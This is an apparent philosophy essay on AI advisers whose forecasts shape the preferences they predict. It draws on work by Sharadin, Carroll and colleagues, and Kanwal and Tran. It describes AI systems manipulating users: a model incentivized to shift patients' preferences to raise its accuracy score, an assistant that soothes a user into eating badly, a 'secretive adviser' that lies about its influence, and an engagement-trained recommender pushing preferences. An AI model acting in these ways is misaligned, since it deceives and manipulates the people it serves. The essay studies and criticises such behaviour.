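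The case for boatbuilding would be stronger if Ana would be glad she took it up and would regret not doing so. None of Harman's examples counts against choosing on this basis, although she leaves open whether other cases might. But the forecast can influence regret as well as gladness. If Ana had never heard of boatbuilding, she would not have missed it. Now the adviser has told her she would love it, and if she stays away for years, she might regret it simply because she believed the forecast.

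Howard (2015) argues in *Transforming Others* that when one person decides for another, predictions that the other will be glad can help to justify the decision only if they cover all the relevant possible futures. In one supposedly true story, an old circus clown blessed his father for breaking his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted his son's gratitude. But with his legs intact, the son might have become a contented baker, grateful that his father had left him alone.

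Ana could also ask other boatbuilders what the life is like. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman, 2015) argues that a woman can rationally decide whether to become a mother by relying on what others say about motherhood. It also discusses the objection that parents may be unreliable witnesses because they are glad their children exist. Boatbuilders attached to their boats and their friends might be unreliable for a similar reason. If they had all taken up boatbuilding on the same adviser's recommendation, their agreement would be even weaker evidence, since its forecasts might have made them all enthusiastic.

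### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to illustrate adaptive preferences, which form when people adjust what they want to what they can have. The fox's opinion is no evidence about the grapes, because he would have called them sour however sweet they were. Ana's endorsement would also be no evidence that boats suit her if the forecast would have made her endorse them either way.

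Ana also differs from the fox because the forecast gave her an extra option. She came to want something she hadn't known about, whereas the fox stopped wanting something because he couldn't have it. The forecast would have narrowed her choices only if the adviser's confidence about boats had stopped her from considering anything else.

Philosophers disagree about what makes adaptive preferences a problem. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) discusses Dale Dorsey's argument that the adaptation itself is irrelevant and that something else explains what is wrong in each case. For example, if a woman has learned to be content with poverty, the problem may simply be that poverty is bad for her, wherever her contentment came from. On Dorsey's approach, we would ask what boatbuilding does for Ana rather than how she came to love boats. That seems right if the question is how well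 her life is going. But anyone who uses her endorsement as evidence still has to ask where it came from, because its strength depends on whether she would have endorsed boats without the forecast.

Adaptive preferences need not be bad for the people who have them. Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad from another. After a transformative experience, what she now prefers may really have become better for her than the alternatives. But before the experience, she might have done better to choose a different experience that would have changed her in another way. Terlazzo argues that both claims hold on all the most widely defended theories of well-being.

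After five years, boats may be the best pursuit for Ana. She has the skills, the friends and the taste for the work, and she would lose much of this if she switched to bees. But bees may still have been the better choice on the day she asked. In that case, her endorsement would be a good reason for her to stay in the workshop, but a poor reason for a friend with the same temperament to join her or for the adviser to conclude that it had recommended the right pursuit.

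### Believing a forecast and having a reason to make it true

When Ana first hears the forecast, she has no endorsement to examine and must decide whether to believe the adviser. If believing the forecast will help make it true, she may seem to have an excellent reason to believe it.

Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, examines this kind of reasoning with the example of an eccentric millionaire who offers someone a million dollars if he believes he will be a millionaire. If he believes it, he will get the money and be right. If he believes he won't be a millionaire, he will get nothing and again be right. He therefore has good evidence that the belief that he will be a millionaire would be true if he held it. But he has no such evidence that he will be a millionaire, because that depends on a belief he has yet to form.

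Paul Grice thought that nobody could properly acquire a belief like this. Suppose his going to London depended on his accepting that he would go. He would have satisfactory evidence that he would go only if he had already accepted it. Other people could predict his trip from what he believed, but he couldn't use his own belief as evidence before he had it. Grice's argument seems to imply that the man with the millionaire at his door should conclude that he won't be rich, since he doesn't yet believe that he will. Antill replies that this treats the man's evidence as fixed before he starts thinking, even though his conclusion will change it. Antill thinks the evidence isn't enough to justify belief, disbelief or even suspending judgement.

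Antill reserves "self-fulfilling" for beliefs that guarantee their own truth, whereas Ana's belief would only change her chances. But a similar problem arises with probabilities. On the S-shaped curve, forecasts of about 15% and 85% were both correct once the adviser had announced them. If Ana believes whatever the adviser tells her, she could be correctly doubtful or correctly hopeful, and the evidence doesn't favour either. On the straight curve, only a belief of 50% would be correct, so the evidence would settle what she should believe, even though the forecast had a large effect on her.

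The philosopher David Velleman thinks intentions are self-fulfilling beliefs about what one will do. If so, as Holton explains in *Free Will XV*, a set of lecture notes on Velleman's work, a person may be able to affirm any of several incompatible propositions and be right. Some philosophers infer that she may believe whichever is most useful to believe. Antill objects that this confuses acquiring a true belief with finding out what is true. The man in the example is sure to acquire a true belief whichever way he makes up his mind, but he can't learn from this whether he will be a millionaire.

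Antill's solution depends on distinguishing two kinds of reason. A pragmatic reason shows that it would be good to have a belief, such as a prize for believing that pigs can fly. An optimistic reason shows that it would be good if the belief were true. Antill agrees with the usual view that pragmatic reasons can't justify a belief. But Antill argues that when someone knows her belief will determine the outcome, she can decide what will be true, and she should believe whatever would be best if true.

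*Permissivism and self-fulfilling propositions* proposes instead that epistemic rationality, which governs what to believe, is about tracking truths that don't depend on the believer's mind. If so, it doesn't govern self-fulfilling beliefs. On either account, knowing that a belief would come true if adopted is not enough to decide whether to adopt it.

Ana can therefore accept that the forecast will come true if she believes it, and still ask whether she has a reason to make it true. Suppose she has committed herself to a year in the workshop, and her belief will affect only whether she loves it or puts up with it. She then has a good reason to believe the forecast, because loving it would be better. But if she is still choosing between boats and bees, and would love whichever she expected to love, this reason supports both equally. To choose between them, she would have to find out how each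 would affect her back and her savings, and how much time each would leave her with her father.

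## When telling someone a forecast amounts to shaping them

Ana can look into the costs of boats and bees herself, but her adviser has to decide what to tell her first. It may know that saying "you will love boats" will make her more likely to love them. This would be shaping her if it changed what she wants other than by giving her reasons that bear on boats. If the adviser bases its forecast on how patient Ana is, the forecast gives her a reason to try boats. But if the same words would have worked for any pursuit, they give her no reason to prefer boats, and any change they cause in what she wants is shaping. Most forecasts probably change what people want partly by giving reasons and partly by shaping.

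### The doctor who defended an accuracy score

Doctors should treat unconscious patients as those patients would have wanted, but most patients have left no instructions, and relatives are unreliable judges. Some researchers therefore propose training models to predict which treatment an unconscious patient would prefer. Sharadin warns in *Predicting and Preferring* that such a model could become more accurate either by bringing its predictions closer to what patients prefer or by changing what patients prefer. Training that rewards only accuracy does not favor one over the other.

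Sharadin imagines a doctor whose hospital uses a model called Happy Patient, which has predicted that a patient prefers radiation to surgery. Because both would work equally well, the doctor schedules radiation. But the patient prefers surgery. The doctor then suggests that the patient look at statistics on deaths during surgery and some gruesome pictures of operations that went wrong. When the patient declines, the doctor complains about the damage to the model's accuracy score, and the patient asks for a referral.

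A doctor may be justified in trying to change a patient's preferences for the sake of the patient's health, as in Sharadin's example of persuading a Christian Scientist to want a blood transfusion. Making a model's prediction accurate isn't a good enough reason to do so. Sharadin still accepts that predictions may sometimes influence patients, because hearing that one prefers something makes one somewhat more likely to prefer it, and a ban on all influence would rule out using any such model. Making a prediction can therefore be permissible if it changes the patient's preference only as a side effect, and not as a means of making the prediction accurate.

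To apply this distinction to software, which may have no intentions, Sharadin replaces intentions with incentives and says a model has an incentive to do whatever would improve its score. Of the two training methods described earlier, one refits the adviser's forecast to the latest outcomes, and the other keeps whichever forecasts score best. Both advisers influence Ana, but only the second uses its influence to improve its score.

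### Whether trials should wait for proof

Sharadin wants a model that is "manifestly, provably not incentivized" to shape patients' preferences, and finds no method in machine learning for showing that a model meets this standard. Sharadin argues that ethics committees should block any experiment involving patients until researchers can give some meaningful assurance on this point.

Accuracy alone can't provide this assurance. Van Amsterdam and van Geloven point out that hospitals adopt many prediction models because they were accurate in validation studies. But a model that shaped its patients could do very well in such a study.

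But the demand is too strong if it covers all research with patients, because a prediction can't shape anyone if nobody reads it. Researchers could ask conscious patients which treatment they would want, compare their answers with sealed predictions, and train the model only on those comparisons. This would remove the reward for influence, as in the oracle design that scores only unread answers. A ban on all trials would block this study, even though it would carry almost none of the risk that worries Sharadin and would provide some of the missing assurance.

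Sealed trials would still fall short of proof. A model might exaggerate because of earlier training, or a company might later choose between versions by their accuracy with real patients. Even a model with no incentive to influence people can do so, as Ana's honest forecast of 50% does. Before a hospital shows predictions to patients, it should therefore want to know how much the predictions change patients' preferences, as well as how the developer trained the model.

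Oddly, Sharadin's argument fits Ana better than it fits unconscious patients. Ana hears the prediction directly and then has years in which her preferences could come to match it. An unconscious patient can't hear a prediction, so it could influence her only indirectly, such as through relatives who hear it and repeat it when she wakes.

In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2024) raise a similar worry about software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In their invented example, a tool rates an 18-year-old drug offender as high-risk, the judge sends him to prison, and he joins a gang there for protection. Soon after his release, he kills a man in a robbery. The prediction comes true because of the sentence it led to. They still reject a moratorium, arguing that judges' own hunches can fulfil themselves in the same way and are harder to inspect.

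Their reply also applies to Ana. It is reasonable to hold a popular AI adviser to a higher standard than friends and careers counsellors, who tell people "you'd love it" all the time without anyone asking for proof that they have no stake in being right. A friend's mistaken enthusiasm affects a few people, while the same bias in the adviser could affect millions.

### Three tests

Sharadin's argument suggests a purpose test, under which a forecast shapes Ana if the adviser chose it for its effect on her. A disclosure test would depend on whether the adviser told her about that effect, and a consent test would depend on whether she would reject the process if she understood it.

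The consent test draws on *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), which distinguishes permissible changes of preference from manipulation. The paper points out that people have preferences about which preferences to have and how they come to have them. Ana might be delighted to become someone who loves boats, but still object if it happened because a machine said she would. The paper cites the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that subliminal influence interferes with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the preferences it gives them. On this account, learning and deliberately working on one's own character are acceptable ways to change.

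Sharadin's doctor is a problem for the disclosure test, because the doctor told the patient what the pictures were for and showing them was still unacceptable. Disclosure can't be enough if the person has no good way to refuse, or if what the adviser discloses is outrageous. The doctor fails the other two tests, because the doctor chose the pictures for their effect and the patient rejected the process by asking for a referral.

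The purpose test is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. Suppose Ana asks a friend to keep her spirits up over the winter, and the friend keeps telling her she'll love boats by spring. The friend fails the test because he chooses these words for their effect, but Ana asked for that effect. An adviser that only corrects its errors passes the test, although it may influence many people without their knowing it.

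The result of the consent test depends heavily on when someone applies it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who wants an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is truly content, though this outcome might have horrified her at the start. Similarly, if Ana first considers the process after five years of happy boatbuilding, she may approve of it only because she loves boats.

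The adviser should therefore ask her whether she wants to hear the forecast before giving it. It can't describe the forecast without revealing it, but it can ask a general question: "If I tell you that you'd love something, you may become more likely to love it. Do you still want to know?"

People would answer differently. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that takes a position and tries to influence its users, more than opposed any other behaviour the study examined. Many wanted AI to leave the decision to them, and others worried about bias. Some of the other 82% may not have raised the matter, so they cannot all be counted as approving. Franklin and colleagues also warn against letting a weak preference about one's preferences automatically override a strong ordinary one. If Ana badly wants something to do with her days, her slight unease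 about a machine's influence need not override that desire.

### Four advisers

The tests give different verdicts on four advisers Ana might have.

The calibrated adviser faces the straight response curve, where only one forecast is correct, and tells her 50% without mentioning that her chance would have been 30% if it had said nothing. The encouraging adviser faces the S-shaped curve, where forecasts of 15% and 85% would both be correct, and picks 85% because it wants her to love boats. The secretive adviser knows that its forecast of 50% will raise her chance by 20 points, but when she asks whether hearing it will affect her, it says no. The candid adviser tells her that her chance was 30% before she heard the forecast and is 50% now.

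| Adviser | Did it choose the forecast for its effect? | Did it tell Ana about the effect? | Would she reject the process if she understood it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | No | No | Perhaps not |
| Encouraging | Yes | Not unless it explains its choice | It depends on why the adviser wants her to love boats |
| Secretive | Not necessarily | No, and it misled her | Probably |
| Candid | No | Yes | She can judge for herself, but only after hearing it |

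The calibrated adviser can fairly say that Ana asked for a forecast and that any other number would have been wrong. But it left out a sentence explaining that the forecast itself would affect her preference, and without that explanation she will take the 50% as a description of what she was already like.

The encouraging adviser can't use the same defence, since accuracy gave it no reason to prefer 85% to 15%. Ana might still be happy with its choice if she had already committed to a year in the workshop. She would feel differently if she learned that the adviser's owner sells timber. An adviser that chose 85% by tossing a coin would pass the purpose test, but she might like that even less, because nobody would have considered whether boats were good for her.

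The secretive adviser is the worst of the four, even if its forecast is accurate and it means well. It lies about the effect, which takes away her chance to object or look for a second opinion. The candid adviser treats her best, but it would do even better to ask whether she wants a forecast before giving one.

If an adviser caused a change in Ana's preferences, that may also affect how it should treat her afterwards. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that AI systems that learn people's moral preferences should follow legitimate changes, such as those that come from thinking over all the information, but might ignore illegitimate ones. Ignoring Ana's love of boats would be a poor way to make amends, though. The adviser should keep helping her with boats, even if it leaves her case out when deciding what to tell the next person.

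### Why silence is not neutral

If the adviser says nothing, Ana may never think of boats and may spend the next ten years on something she likes less. One could argue that silence determines what she comes to want as surely as a forecast does, and that an adviser which can't avoid influencing her may as well choose the influence that will make her happiest.

The first half of this objection is right. Ana asked for help, and an adviser that deliberately withholds a good suggestion is responsible for what she misses. Silence can also steer her. An adviser that keeps quiet about bees because it wants her to choose boats fails the purpose test, even if it announces nothing.

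Some kinds of influence are still more acceptable than others. If the adviser stays silent, Ana will be influenced by her brother, her neighbours and leaflets, but she doesn't trust any of these the way she trusts a good forecaster. Because of that trust, a forecast pushes her towards one pursuit. An honest description of a boatyard influences her too, but it gives her something to think about, whereas a false forecast of 100% only gives her something to believe.

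Silence is still a useful baseline for measuring influence, and Carroll and Foote define influence by comparison with an AI system that does nothing. This comparison shows how much the adviser changed Ana, but not whether the change was for the worse.

The adviser also has an option between making a forecast and staying silent. As the experiments on recommendation lists suggested, it can recommend that she visit a boatyard without predicting how she will feel about it, but she then doesn't get its opinion on which of a dozen suggestions is worth her weekends.

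### Telling her what the forecast does

Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that such predictions create new responsibilities for developers of predictive systems, the organisations that use them, and regulators. The earlier paper on risk assessment describes some of these responsibilities. Developers should make tools that predict what would happen under each sentence a court could impose, and should be held responsible for the resulting harm if they don't. Courts should require an audit of a tool's influence before using it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner similarly propose judging predictive systems by the strength of their influence as well as their accuracy.

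For Ana, the equivalent would be two forecasts, one for if she hears the prediction and one for if she doesn't. An American court case shows why two might not be enough. Eric Loomis received a long sentence after a tool called COMPAS rated him as likely to reoffend. The court said it would have imposed the same sentence without considering the scores. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that the court should also have asked what sentence it would have imposed if the scores had been different. On the S-shaped curve, telling Ana "85%, or 30% if I had said nothing" would leave out the most important fact, that a forecast of 15% would also have come true.

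Developers can't always get the baseline from their records. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen imagine that courts happened to imprison people with blue hair especially often, and that prison makes people reoffend. Blue hair would then predict reoffending, but only because of the prison sentences. Similarly, if earlier advisers often told people with tidy desks that they would love boats, a tidy desk might now predict a love of boats. If a new adviser learned this pattern, its forecast would still depend on the earlier advisers' influence, even if it kept the forecast secret.

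There is little evidence on whether telling Ana about the effect would weaken it. Bauer and Gill tested the disclosure of scores, not a warning about their influence. They suggest that the mistaken scores in their experiment influenced people by anchoring their beliefs about what others expected of them. For example, an employee who learns that software predicted poor performance may take that prediction as the standard she has to meet. When the person making the decision had overridden the score, the effect appeared only if the score came from an algorithm rather than a human expert. This side effect of disclosure matters because regulators often want companies to reveal such scores.

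The wheel-of-fortune experiment suggests that a warning would not remove the whole effect. The situation-comedy experiment included a warning, but only about the system's reliability, and the results were unclear. To test disclosure properly, researchers could tell one group "50%" and another "50%, but it would be 30% if we hadn't told you", then compare how many in each group came to love the activity.

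If the warning does work, and leads half the people like Ana to ignore the forecast, the correct forecast falls to about 36%, as in the earlier calculation, and the adviser's influence falls from 20 points to about 6. Telling people "Your chance is 50%, and 20 points of that are my doing" would then make the statement false. The adviser would need a statement that stays true after people have heard all of it, including the part about its influence.

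The adviser could also announce only the silent baseline, as the oracle rewarded for unread answers would. The adviser should then tell Ana that this number leaves out the effect of hearing it, or she will reasonably think the adviser has misjudged her.

### Equal descriptions and a trial first

An adviser could try to cancel its influence by describing every path in equally favourable terms, telling Ana that she would love boats, bees and choral singing. But the same words can still sway her more towards one path than another. Suppose she is harder to persuade about bees, so that her chance of loving them after a forecast f is 0.1 + 0.3f. If the adviser told her 80% for both boats and bees, her chance would be 68% for boats and 34% for bees. Both forecasts would be too high, especially the one for bees, where the honest forecast is about 14%.

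Equal praise also hides information that Ana would want, such as whether boatbuilding really does suit her better. And the adviser still has to choose which pursuits to praise, so any it leaves out get no help. It would be better to describe each pursuit with equal care, including what a dull day in the workshop is like, what the tools cost and how many boatbuilders have bad backs. Such facts may also change what Ana wants, but by giving her reasons.

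Letting her try boats before she hears the forecast has fewer drawbacks. She could write down what she thought of her first afternoon before the adviser told her anything, and later compare its forecast with her notes.

The main drawback is the time this takes. Ana can't try forty pursuits, and she wanted the forecast partly so she wouldn't have to. A short trial also wouldn't show her the later years, where a good adviser could help most. A reasonable compromise would be for the adviser to suggest a few pursuits without saying how much she would love each one, let her try them, and then offer its forecasts, with the silent baseline, if she still wants them.

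### Penalising the change itself

Developers could also build a limit on influence into the adviser's training. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version for recommender systems. The method first learns from past data how users' preferences respond to what a system shows them. It then simulates how a new system would change those preferences before anybody uses it, and penalises changes that stray too far from "safe" ones. The safe references were the preferences users started with and those they would develop if they saw random recommendations.

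In a simulation, a system trained only for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards one narrow region. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced the engagement score by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. It also raised the value of what users chose, judged by their original preferences, from −0.08 to 6.21. Carroll and Dragan's team designed the simulated users so that a system would gain by manipulating them, and they caution that the results might not apply to real people. A company using the penalty would also have to accept lower engagement.

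Applied to a forecaster, a penalty of this kind has a further cost. Suppose the developer of Ana's adviser adds a penalty for moving her away from her silent baseline, so that the adviser minimises

(f − p(f))² + w(p(f) − 0.3)²

The first term penalises error, the second penalises influence, and w sets how much influence matters. On the straight curve, with w = 0, the adviser honestly announces 50%. With w = 1, it announces about 27%, although 36% of people who hear this come to love boats. As w grows, the forecast approaches 17%, which leaves Ana's chance at 30%. The adviser would then be telling her something false for its effect on her, which the purpose test forbids. Saying nothing would also have left her chance at 30%, without the falsehood.

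The deeper difficulty is deciding which preferences to protect. In 2024, Carroll and Foote's group compared eight answers and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful. Judging the result by a person's final preferences lets the AI change her until she approves. Judging by her initial preferences can trap her in them or make her miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. Judging by the preferences she would have developed without the AI gives up the chance that it could help her develop better ones.

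The group also tried a stricter rule, on which an AI may act only if its policy is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could end up with. In many cases, only doing nothing satisfies this rule. If Ana could end up either loving boats or wishing she had never heard of them, the adviser would have to keep quiet.

Another of the group's examples shows why mathematics alone can't settle the matter. An AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first step at −100 but, once converted, rates each later step at +100. For an AI that adds up the ratings he gives at each step, converting him soon becomes worthwhile. Most people would call this manipulation, but the same numbers could describe Ana's miserable first winter in the workshop and the years of contentment that follow. Carroll and colleagues note that the same influence can seem desirable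 when the story changes and the mathematics stays the same.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI will influence what people want and propose five limits on that influence. An AI system should not set a person's short-term wants against her deeper values, and she should endorse the result on reflection. It should not change her preferences too far or too fast, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

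Two of these limits would do little to restrain Ana's adviser. Kanwal and Tran judge reflective endorsement by the preferences a person ends up with, so an adviser that makes Ana glad of boats automatically meets that requirement. The limit on false beliefs would rule out the secretive adviser, since Ana would wrongly think her chance had been 50% all along. It would still allow an adviser to openly choose the more favourable of two accurate forecasts.

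The proposal therefore has to rely mainly on the limit on how far her preferences may change. Kanwal and Tran would compare her preferences at each point in time with what they would have been under some baseline, and cap both the gap at any one time and the total over the whole period. A gap of 20 percentage points in each of five years would total 100 points. A lasting love of boats would use up far more of the allowance than a craze that was over by Easter, although most people would consider the lasting love the better result.

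Kanwal and Tran do not settle how large the allowance should be or which baseline to use, and they report no experiments. They suggest that the baseline for an AI tutor might be a human tutor rather than no teaching. For Ana's adviser, it could be silence, a friend's advice or a careers counsellor who also tells people what they will love. If the counsellor is the baseline, the limit on the adviser's influence rises with the counsellor's own influence.
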